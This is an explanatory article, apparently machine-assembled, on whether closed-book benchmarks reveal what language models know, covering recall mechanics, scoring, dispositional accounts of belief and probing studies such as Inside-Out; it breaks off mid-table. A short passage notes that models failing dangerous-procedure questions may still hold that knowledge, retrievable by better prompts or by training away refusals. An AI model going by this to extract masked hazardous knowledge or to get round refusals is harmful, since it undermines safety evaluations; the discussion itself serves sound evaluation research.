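# Can behavioural tests show what a language model knows when it does not use all it knows?

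## What does a knowledge test observe, and what is inferred from it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. During training, its developer runs it on a very large body of writing and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, to improve its predictions. The model learns facts in this way, as well as grammar and style. A model trained on enough articles about British pop music will often complete a sentence about the band Oasis correctly without being given an article to consult.

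Researchers test which facts a model has picked up in this way by asking it closed-book questions, which are factual questions it must answer without search, tools or supplied documents, and counting the right answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 such questions, including ones about the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim and the university where David Hibbett took his first degree. Researchers usually treat the number of right answers as a measure of what the model knows. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to doubt this. It reports that leading models can complete the original passage for nearly every fact in its test, yet miss many of the same facts when asked for them directly.

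### From question to answer

The answer to the question "Where did Oasis play their first show?" is the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A language model runs a fixed sequence of computations to get from the question to an answer, and most disputes about what models know arise because researchers look at different parts of that sequence.

The software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The older models GPT-2 and GPT-J have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Common words get a token of their own, while rarer names fall into pieces: "Pietro Mennea" becomes Piet, ro, Men and nea, an example that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, and then it revises that list layer by layer. The list at one layer, for one position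 in the text, is a hidden state. Each layer makes two additions to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text, while the feed-forward update works on one position at a time. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so for a ten-token question it computes 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers, before it produces the first word of an answer.

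Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the hidden state at "Oasis" can draw on "Where did" but not on the later words "play" or "show". At that position, nothing in the question yet distinguishes the band from a spring in the desert. If the question began "In which club did the band Oasis…", the hidden state at "Oasis" could also draw on "club" and "band". This is one mechanical reason why two wordings of a question can lead to different answers. Only the last position has access to the whole question, and the model makes its prediction from there.

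Geva and colleagues traced how a stored fact reaches that last position in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Early feed-forward layers add associated material to the hidden state at the end of the subject's name (for "Iron Man", tokens such as Marvel, Avenger and Stark). Information about the relation (in the Oasis question, "first show") travels to the last position. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. They studied only queries that the models answered correctly, so their account describes successful recall, but it suggests several places where recall could fail. The weights might contain no link between Oasis and the Boardwalk, the early layers might fail to retrieve an existing link under this wording, or the link might be retrieved but a better-known venue might still outscore the Boardwalk at the end.

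The model's final matrix turns the last position's hidden state into one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into output probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The program then samples a token from these probabilities, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It adds the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one until the answer is complete. In a reasoning mode, the model writes intermediate text before its answer, and that text also becomes input. For example, a model that has just written "Oasis are a band from Manchester" uses that sentence to compute its next hidden states.

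The rule for picking tokens can affect whether a test elicits the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "Manchester" as the first token and 0.4 to "Boardwalk". After "Manchester", it gives 0.6 to "Academy" and 0.4 to "Apollo", two other venues in the city. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.30 for Manchester Academy, 0.20 for Manchester Apollo and 0.40 for the Boardwalk, which is the right answer and the most probable of the three. A program that always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding) still answers "Manchester Academy" every time, because it starts with "Manchester". If the program instead draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the Boardwalk comes up in 40% of answers, and a tester who draws eight answers has a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025),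 in *Inside-Out*, raise this problem as a reason not to judge a model's knowledge by any single generated answer.

Finally, a person or, more often, another language model has to grade the answer. "Manchester" correctly answers the question as worded, but if the expected answer is the name of the club, the grader must decide how to mark it. Calderon and colleagues have a separate label for answers that are right at a different level of detail. Haas and colleagues use three labels (correct, incorrect, not attempted) and found that automatic graders were inconsistent on cases like the following. The reference answer for how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour was 200, and a model answered three a minute, which is 180 an hour.

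### Where a researcher can look

The finished answer is the most obvious place to look for knowledge, and the only one available to a tester who works through a chat window. The output probabilities show more because they also cover answers the model did not give. In the invented example above, they would show that a model which always names the Academy puts the Boardwalk first. A behavioural test uses only the model's output, which includes both the answer and these probabilities. The hidden states are not part of the output, and studying them requires access to the model's internal computations.

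Researchers cannot read a hidden state directly, so they commonly use a small classifier called a probe. They run the model on many answers already known to be right or wrong, record the hidden states, and train the probe to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the probe then succeeds on new cases, the hidden states contain information about correctness, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that later layers may never use that information.

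Researchers often use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to report how well scores from a probe or any other method separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the AUROC is 0.75.

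A language model's output token holds less information than the probabilities behind it, which in turn hold less than the hidden states. The token is a single choice among tens of thousands of candidates, whose probabilities are all computed from one hidden state among hundreds. It would therefore not be surprising to find information in the hidden states that is missing from the answer. It is harder to decide whether that information counts as knowledge.

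### From a score to a capability

A knowledge test produces graded answers, which the model gave to particular wordings under one decoding rule. People draw much broader conclusions from these answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities.

Psychologists met this difficulty long ago, when testing traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what its designers intend it to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes several accounts of construct validity. In 1989 Messick proposed the one that best fits closed-book questions, and Kane later refined it. On their account, validity lies in the evidence and assumptions that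 connect a measurement to its interpretation and use. A knowledge test requires three such connections, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The first inference is from the model's answers on the test to its answers in general. It assumes that another wording, decoding rule or grader would have given much the same result, and that the questions are a fair sample of the facts being tested. Neither assumption is safe. For example, 119 of the 4,326 questions in the original SimpleQA, from which Haas and colleagues drew their 1,000, asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. But a tester can check these assumptions by ordinary means, with more phrasings, more samples and a better balance of topics.

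Inferring what is in the model's weights from its answers is a different kind of step. It assumes that the model had no other way of arriving at its right answers, and that it would have answered the others correctly if the facts were in its weights. Asking more often does not secure either assumption. If the model never mentioned the Boardwalk across twenty phrasings and a thousand samples, that would firmly establish that it does not say "the Boardwalk". It would be evidence about the weights only to the extent that models produce encoded facts under such conditions, which is what is in dispute.

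Scoring rules can make this step even less clear, because a model's score can change with its willingness to guess even when the facts stored in its weights stay the same. The main score for SimpleQA Verified is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 500 of the 1,000 questions correctly, answers 250 incorrectly and declines the other 250. Its score is about 57. If the same model also guessed on those 250 and got 25 right, it would have more correct answers, but its score would fall to 52.5.

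The last inference is from what the weights contain to what the model can do. It assumes that the model can use a fact when a task calls for it, and that it can't make up for a missing one. Either assumption may be false. A model might encode the Boardwalk fact, name the club when asked about it, and still leave it out of a biography of the band where it belongs. Another might lack the fact but find it in seconds with a search tool. Capability also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, training or other methods testers use to try to get a model's best performance. A closed-book test with one plain prompt involves very little elicitation.

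Not every user of a score needs to make all of these inferences. Someone who wants a chatbot for a music quiz only needs to infer how often it will answer correctly in general. The further inferences matter to developers who want to know why a model fails, and to anyone who has to say what it could do when other people use it.

### Knowledge credited and knowledge missed

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that factors unrelated to what a test is supposed to measure may help or hinder performance. In a knowledge test, these factors can make a model seem to know more or less than it does.

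A tester can credit a model with knowledge that it lacks. With four options per question, blind guessing scores 25% on average. Open questions are harder to guess, but a model that encodes only that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played the Boardwalk might correctly guess that Oasis played there. Test sets also end up in the web text that developers train models on, and according to Barez and colleagues, even one copy can inflate a score. A model that has memorised a leaked question and its answer does, in a sense, have that fact, but its score no longer represents its knowledge of the thousands of facts that did not leak.

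A tester can also wrongly conclude that a model lacks knowledge it has. Any of the problems above is enough to cause this error: an unlucky wording, a greedily chosen first token, a strict grader or a refusal. A recall failure, in which the model gives a wrong answer about a fact it encodes, also causes it.

The two errors can cancel out in the overall score. Suppose a model encodes 60 of the 100 facts on a test, recalls 50 of those, and correctly guesses 10 of the 40 it does not encode. Its score of 60% matches the share of facts it encodes, but the test has misjudged 20 of the 100 facts.

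Researchers have established ways to avoid crediting a model with knowledge it lacks, such as using fresh questions and answers that are hard to guess. Knowledge that a test misses is harder to deal with, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the fact is in the model's weights. This problem is the main subject from here on. Developers who want to make a model more reliable need to know whether the fact is there, because that determines what they should fix. Calderon and colleagues argue that facts missing from the weights call for larger models or broader training data, whereas facts that a model encodes but does not recall call for later training that improves its use of what it already has. A developer who mistakes one problem for the other may spend a lot on data the model did not need.

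Wrong answers on a knowledge test can give false reassurance about safety. Gekhman and colleagues point out that knowledge a model does not normally express may surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information. The same concern applies when a developer reports that a model failed a set of questions about a dangerous procedure and concludes that it could not help anyone carry it out. The developer is inferring from wrong answers that the model lacks the knowledge. If the weights do contain the missing steps, a user with a better prompt, or with the means to train the model further, may be able to get them.

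## Does a model know a fact that it does not use?

Suppose a model's weights link Oasis to the Boardwalk, but the model names another venue whenever someone asks where the band first played. Whether it knows the answer depends on what knowledge is. Most philosophers treat knowledge as a kind of belief, traditionally one that is true and justified, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). They therefore disagree about unused facts mostly because they disagree about belief. Some think believing a fact means having it stored, some think it means being disposed to act on it, and others think the fact must both be stored and guide behaviour.

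### Storage

On a storage account, which philosophers call representationalism, believing something means having a representation of it in the mind. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, thinks about other things for several days, and then mentions the fact to a daughter during a video about molluscs. On this account, Kai believed it throughout because it stayed in memory. By the same reasoning, the model knows about the Boardwalk, whatever it answers, because the link is in its weights.

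Few representationalists would accept so short an argument. In the version that the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended, the representation must also be "apt to be deployed" in reasoning and decisions. Kai's fact about snails meets this condition because a video brought it to mind, but a link that no question ever activates would not. The simpler version, in which storage is enough, is closer to how researchers talk when they mention the "knowledge contained in language models". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) lists this among several loose phrases.

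The bare form has trouble with some cases of human memory. Someone memorises word pairs such as bird/truck and two weeks later has forgotten almost all of them, but learns the forgotten pairs more easily the second time. Some memory of the pairs remained, yet it would be odd to say this person knows which word went with "bird".

What counts as one stored fact is also unclear. People who know that there are eight planets also believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, but nobody stores each of these beliefs separately. A common solution is to count a belief as implicit if the person can quickly derive it from something stored. But quickness is a matter of degree. If a model's weights link Oasis's first gig to the Boardwalk, and the Boardwalk to Manchester, the model can write down both facts in a reasoning mode and conclude that Oasis first played in Manchester. Whether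 it knew this before it started writing depends on how many steps of derivation one allows.

### Dispositions

*Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) presents an account on which believing that there is beer in the fridge means being disposed to act and react as a believer would, for example by going to the fridge when you want a beer and feeling surprised if you find none. On this account, what is inside the head matters only because it produces this pattern. The encyclopedia gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head. Similarly, someone who tests a language model only through a chat window can observe its answers but not what happens inside it.

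Surprise is a feeling, and a language model may not have feelings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) therefore separates wide dispositionalism, which includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, from narrow dispositionalism, which excludes them. A behavioural test can address only the narrow kind.

According to interpretationism, a related view, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it helps to predict its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applied a similar standard and found that highly capable models behave coherently enough for an underlying belief state to predict their outputs well, while early models often do not. By this standard, there would be no reason to say that a model knows a stored fact that does not affect any of its outputs, because attributing that knowledge to the model would not improve any prediction.

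Behaviour also depends on what someone wants. A Muscovite who believed in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet. A dispositionalist can reply that this person would have spoken up in a different political climate. Similarly, a model that refuses questions about a dangerous procedure might answer them if someone reversed the training that made it refuse. So a dispositionalist has to decide which conditions count before judging what a model knows.

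### The packed glass

The simplest analysis of dispositions leaves no room for such a decision:

an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred

On this analysis, a model knows where Oasis first played if and only if it would answer "the Boardwalk" when asked, so one fair question is enough to show whether it knows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the standard counterexample, a fragile glass packed in protective material. The glass would not break if someone struck it, but it still seems fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask because it prevents the breaking without changing the glass. A fink instead removes the disposition at the moment of the test, like a device that cuts the power to a live wire whenever someone is about to touch it. Asking a deployed model a question does not change its weights,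 so a fact that the model stores but that does not appear in its answer is more like the glass than the wire.

A model's failure to give an answer does not show that it lacks the knowledge, because something may be masking that knowledge. Inferring ignorance from the failure relies on the simple analysis, under which a glass is fragile only if it would break when struck. That analysis wrongly classes a glass packed in protective material as not fragile. Similarly, a model that never names the Boardwalk may still have the link, masked by an ambiguous wording or a more famous venue. The failure does not show that the model knows the answer either, just as surviving a blow in the same box does not show that a cup is fragile, since a steel cup would survive too.

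A model can also give the right answer without knowing it, as when it names the Boardwalk by a lucky guess. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a similar case, in which a styrofoam dish is near someone who hates the sound of styrofoam and tears up any dish that makes it. The dish would break if struck, though it is not fragile.

### A mask that never comes off

We readily call a packed glass fragile because people unpack glasses. Suppose instead that no ordinary question ever gets the model to mention the Boardwalk. One might then say that a disposition masked in all ordinary conditions is not really a disposition. The philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen make a similar claim even about the packed glass. They say it lacks the disposition to break when struck and has a different one, to break when struck without packing. Similarly, the model would not be disposed to answer when asked,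 but only to answer when asked in some special way.

One argument against this, which Lewis made about wires, compares an object with an exact duplicate. An identical glass with no packing is plainly fragile. If an object's dispositions depend only on its own make-up, the packed glass must be fragile too. A developer can run actual duplicates of a language model by giving different prompts to two copies of the same weights. If one copy names the Boardwalk in reply to a clearer question, the other has the same capacity, whatever it answers.

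But the duplicate only helps when the mask is outside the weights, as a wording or a decoding rule is. If the obstacle is a stronger link from Oasis to another venue, every copy has it. Philosophers disagree about whether an object's own make-up can include a mask or a fink. Choi describes an object that has the microstructure of a fragile glass, but also a built-in property that would destroy this microstructure if the object were struck. He says the object is not fragile, and several others have criticised his view. This unresolved dispute covers recall failures caused by competition between links in the weights.

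David Manley and Ryan Wasserman avoid the all-or-nothing question. They hold that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible C cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester tries 1,000 wordings of the Oasis question, and one model names the Boardwalk in 600 of them, another in 30 and a third in none. The first is more disposed to answer correctly than the second, and the third is not disposed to at all. The reply about permanent masks seems right about the third model. But if the tester adds 1,000 wordings that include a cue, such as the first letter of the club's name, and the third model gets 900 right, its proportion rises from zero to 45%. The possible wordings are endless, and their account gives no rule for choosing which to include or how much weight to give each.

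The right choice depends on the purpose. *On Dispositional Masks* distinguishes between using dispositions to predict events and to explain them. The reply succeeds for someone predicting what ordinary users will see, because a fact that never appears in ordinary use makes no difference to the prediction. It fails for a developer deciding what to fix, or for anyone worried about what a determined user could extract, because unusual conditions matter to them.

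Some test conditions are unfair because they give the model the answer. Any competent model will say Oasis first played at the Boardwalk after reading a page that says so. A suitable condition must remove an obstacle to answering without supplying the fact. A tester can check this by giving the same cue to a model known to lack the fact and seeing how often it guesses correctly. It is also not enough to say the model would answer "all else being equal". If that only means it would answer unless something stopped it, it is true of every model and every fact.

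### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists deal with the same problem using the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English and fails to understand Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

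Developmental psychologists have used the distinction to design better tests. Babies who drop their toys may know nothing about gravity, or they may just have poor control of their hands. So researchers tested them with puppet shows, which the babies only had to watch. Babies looked longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction without the word "knowledge" to avoid assuming that models have human minds. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely when the models succeed. Researchers then often ask whether the model has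 the competence or found a shortcut. When a model fails, they tend to assume that it lacks the competence, whereas psychologists studying people question what both successes and failures show about competence.

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor, meaning things outside the competence in question that can make a model fail:

- **Task demands.** A tester can ask a model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or can compare the probabilities that it gives to the two. The results differ, and the comparison of probabilities often gives better ones. The question requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which is not needed to use grammar correctly.
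- **Limits on computation.** One experimental model can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because the blank "were too big". After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred "glow sticks".
- **Interference.** A small network learned a general method for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), but answers that it had memorised earlier still spoiled its results on new sums until further training removed them.

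None of these examples involves recalling a fact. The closest is interference, where a memorised answer overrides a correct method, much as a famous venue overrides the Boardwalk. The glow-stick example is a weaker parallel because extra processing can produce an answer that was not stored anywhere. That is fine when testing reasoning, but such an answer would not show that a particular fact was in the weights.

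### Can a claim of competence be wrong?

Anyone who wants to defend a model can blame each failure on an auxiliary factor, and "ideal conditions" is as loose a term as "suitable conditions". Millière and Buckner (2024) raise this worry in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* and note that claims about performance limits need independent evidence, which researchers rarely supply even for humans.

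*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes that a failure is compatible with competence only if some plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than a lack of competence does. Tokenisation may be such an explanation when a model fails a task about the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. Anyone with the tokeniser can check this without looking at the model's score.

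A good explanation of a model's failure also predicts what will happen when the obstacle is removed. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about puzzles in which a model has to change one string of letters in the same way that another was changed. Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that models lack a general capacity for analogy. Others blamed the need to count positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models do badly without running code. If the second group is right, scores should recover when the model can run code, so scores that stay low would be evidence against their explanation.

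Researchers have accepted such a negative result before. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. One project therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with human children. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone says this result might make one feel safer concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

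A claim of competence is testable if it includes both the obstacle and a prediction of what the model would do without it. For example, someone might claim that the model knows about the Boardwalk but failed because the word "Oasis" was ambiguous. That claim loses its support if the model also fails with unambiguous wordings. A claim that the model would answer under some condition or other is not testable, since no finite set of trials could refute it.

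### Use

Millière and Rathkopf think looking inside the model is the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. But on a use account, a representation found there must also guide what the model does. Millière and Buckner compare probes to an apparatus that reads the ripples after someone throws block letters into a pond. The apparatus might recover the word the letters spell, but that would not show that the pond represents it.

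*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein have in mind a general signal that marks statements as true or false.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition requires the signal to be right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. A signal can easily meet this condition for the wrong reason. Earlier probes had scored over 80% on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the two researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently picked up something that matched truth only in the original sentences.

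Under the coherence condition, the signal should be the same for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and should reverse for the negation of either sentence. Coherence alone is too weak, because a signal for "most Westerners believe this" could also meet this condition. Uniformity means that one method of reading the signal works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for a practical reason: a signal that worked differently for every topic would be of little use to researchers.

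Finally, the use condition requires that the model tend to rely on the signal to produce its output. A researcher can test this by changing the signal. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. The researcher pushes its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the signal. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. Changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make the model switch from "are" to "is", but what a model does with a truth depends on its task, and a model that is trying to deceive someone needs the truth as much as an honest one does.

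These conditions do not directly settle the Oasis case. A model could rely on its truth signal in general and still answer "Manchester Academy". To apply the use condition to a single fact, a researcher would have to alter the model's representation of that fact and see whether the output changed in any way, even if the answer stayed the same. For example, if removing the link to the Boardwalk made the model more confident in the Academy, the link had been affecting its output even though the model never gave the right name.

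Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs. The results in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* weaken that doubt for highly capable models. But they concern beliefs that show up in a model's outputs, so they don't help show whether a model knows a fact that doesn't affect its outputs.

### What knowledge adds to belief

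Fierro and colleagues turned each of five philosophical definitions of knowledge into a condition that a language model could meet. They also asked 105 people how much they agreed with each definition. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists.

| Definition | When a model knows a statement | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The statement is true, and the model believes it and everything that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
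| Justified true belief | The statement is true, the model believes it, and there is a partly interpretable justification | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as a basic state | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue | The statement is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
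| Predictive accuracy | The model probably has true belief, in the sense above, about the statement and its relevant consequences | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

Fierro and colleagues say that a model believes a statement if it is highly confident of it compared with the alternatives. A model that is more confident of the Academy than of the Boardwalk therefore does not meet four of their five definitions of knowledge. Only the "knowledge bank" definition might include an unused fact, and both groups rejected it. But on one reading that Fierro and colleagues consider, the bank contains whatever the model asserts, which is nearly the opposite of hidden storage, so the groups may not have been rejecting storage accounts.

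The definitions can also conflict over facts that a model does produce. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues concluded that, in the true-belief sense, it did not know that platypuses are mammals, because its beliefs contradicted each other. It did know this in the justified sense, since it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals, and in the predictive sense, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. The strict true-belief definition seems too demanding for people as well, because nobody believes everything that follows from what they know.

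When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were split, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. In both groups, more people thought models could know things in principle than thought they currently do.

### Four cases

The accounts agree about facts that a model recalls easily, provided that it did not guess the answer. They disagree about facts that are harder to elicit. A model that needs a cue to recall a fact has only some of the dispositions of a knower. Dispositionalists have claimed that such "in-between" cases give their view an advantage over representationalism, but Moore and Botterill (2023) deny this in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*.

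Recognition is also a disposition, but a different one from recall. A model might pick the Boardwalk from a list but never name it unprompted. Gekhman and colleagues would count this towards knowledge, because they define knowledge by how reliably a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. Calderon and colleagues, however, use separate criteria for encoding a fact and knowing it. The table is based on the bare form of the storage account and on the assumption that the cue or list does not give the answer away.

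| Case | Storage account | Dispositional account | Use account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the fact at once | It knows the fact, if the answer came from a stored link | It knows the fact, if it would also answer correctly under other suitable conditions | It knows the fact, if the stored link produced the answer |
| The model recalls the fact only with a cue | It knows the fact | It knows the fact if cued questions count as suitable conditions; otherwise it is an in-between case | It knows the fact, at least when the cue brings the link into use |
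| The model recognises the fact but never produces it | It knows the fact, if recognition depends on a stored link | It is disposed to recognise the fact but not to recall it, so the verdict depends on which disposition matters | The link guides its choices, so it counts as knowledge for that task |
| Only a probe can read the fact | It knows the fact, if the probe reads the fact itself and not something that merely correlates with it | It does not know the fact, unless some suitable condition would bring it out | It does not know the fact, unless changing the representation would change the output |

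## How much more can be read from a model's internals than from its answers?

In the last of those four cases, only a probe can read the fact. To estimate how common such cases are, an experiment has to measure what the outputs reveal and what the hidden states reveal on the same scale. Gekhman and colleagues devised such a scale for *Inside-Out*. Two earlier studies had found signs of a gap between outputs and hidden states, but had not used a common scale.

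### Earlier evidence

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read answers from hidden states using a probe trained without the correct answers. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and trained the probe to give each statement a probability of being true. Exactly one of the statements is true, so they penalised the probe if the two probabilities did not add up to 1. The probe could have met that condition by giving every statement 0.5, so they also penalised it for giving both statements probabilities close to 0.5.

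The probe answered 71.2% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' output probabilities. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with other questions and wrong answers to them, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not. The model may not have been imitating the wrong answers, though, since it behaved much the same when the answers in the prompt were right. Several of the ten datasets also had little to do with stored facts, including one for judging whether film reviews were positive.

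Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, came closer to testing factual recall. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked Blaenavon, the correct answer. Across a set of trivia questions, choosing by probe raised this model's accuracy from 63% to 71%, but it made almost no difference for the version without instruction training (62% instead of 63%).

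These studies compared their probes with a few simple ways of getting an answer from the outputs, and a better way might have done as well as the probe. Another problem, raised by Gekhman and colleagues, is that a probe may recognise a wrong answer by signs of uncertainty in the hidden states, even if the model does not encode the right one. They therefore wanted a measure that compares the answers to a single question with each other and works for both outputs and hidden states.

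### Knowledge as ranking

Their definition starts from a scoring method, which is any procedure that uses the model to give a number to a candidate answer. For the Oasis question, the candidates might include "the Boardwalk" and "the Boardwalk club", which are both right, and the names of several other venues. The researcher pairs every right answer with every plausible wrong one and counts how often the right one scores higher:

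K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

If the researcher asks the question in several wordings, K is the average over them. A stricter score, K*, is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one in every wording, and 0 otherwise. K is similar to an AUROC for a single question, except that K counts a tie as a failure, while an AUROC usually gives it half credit.

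K does not depend on the decoding rule, and it measures whether the model ranks both "NYC" and "New York City" above the wrong cities. But it covers only one fact at a time. A model could get a perfect K for the fact that Paris is the capital of France without encoding that Paris is in France. Gekhman and colleagues leave such related facts out of their definition.

They call a scoring method external if it uses only the model's output probabilities and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal scorer,

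average K with the internal scorer > highest average K with any external scorer + margin

The margin is meant to exclude differences that could easily be due to chance. The condition is demanding because one internal scorer has to beat every possible external one. No experiment can try them all, so researchers can only approximate the condition by comparing the internal scorer with the best external ones available.

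### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which have 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked each model about 1,700 closed-book questions on four relations: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. Capital cities would have been too easy to guess because there are only about 200. "Where is it located?" has several right answers at different levels of detail.

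For each question they generated one answer by greedy decoding and sampled another 1,000 from the model's output probabilities. This gave them plausible wrong answers from the model's own output, which are much harder to rank below the right answer than random names. The reference answer was missing from these answers for 64% of questions, so they added it by hand.

Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged which answers were right. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts and estimated that over 99% of all its verdicts were correct. But wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so a judge that marked every answer wrong would have been nearly as accurate. Of the answers the judge marked right, between 91% and 100% were right, depending on the relation. Looking for the exact reference answer would have missed at least 60% of the right answers, because models often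 phrase them differently. Errors matter most for K*, since a single wrong label can change it from 1 to 0.

They used three external scorers:

- **Generation probability** is the probability that the model would produce the whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
- **Length-adjusted probability** is the geometric mean of those token probabilities, so that long answers do not lose merely for having more tokens.
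- **P(True)** comes from a separate question. The researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of "correct" from the output.

The internal scorer was a linear probe. It took the model's hidden state after the model had read the question and a candidate answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and chose the layer that worked best on a separate set of questions.

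The probe was trained only on questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. If it had been trained on right and wrong answers to any question, most of the wrong ones would have come from questions that the model could not answer. The probe might then have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer, which does not help to choose between two answers to the same question.

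A probe can also learn facts from its own training data, such as a fact about a particular author, and use them in the test. Its success would then not be evidence of what the language model knows. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test. They also trained other classifiers on the text alone, using word frequencies or the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. These classifiers scored between 49.1% and 50.9%, where guessing would score 50%, while a probe on the hidden states scored 64.0%. So the probe had not simply memorised useful facts, but its score was modest, since it was still wrong on more than a third of single answers.

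### The bus and the engine

One question in the test was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores for the six candidate answers were as follows.

| Answer | Right? | Generation probability | Length-adjusted probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
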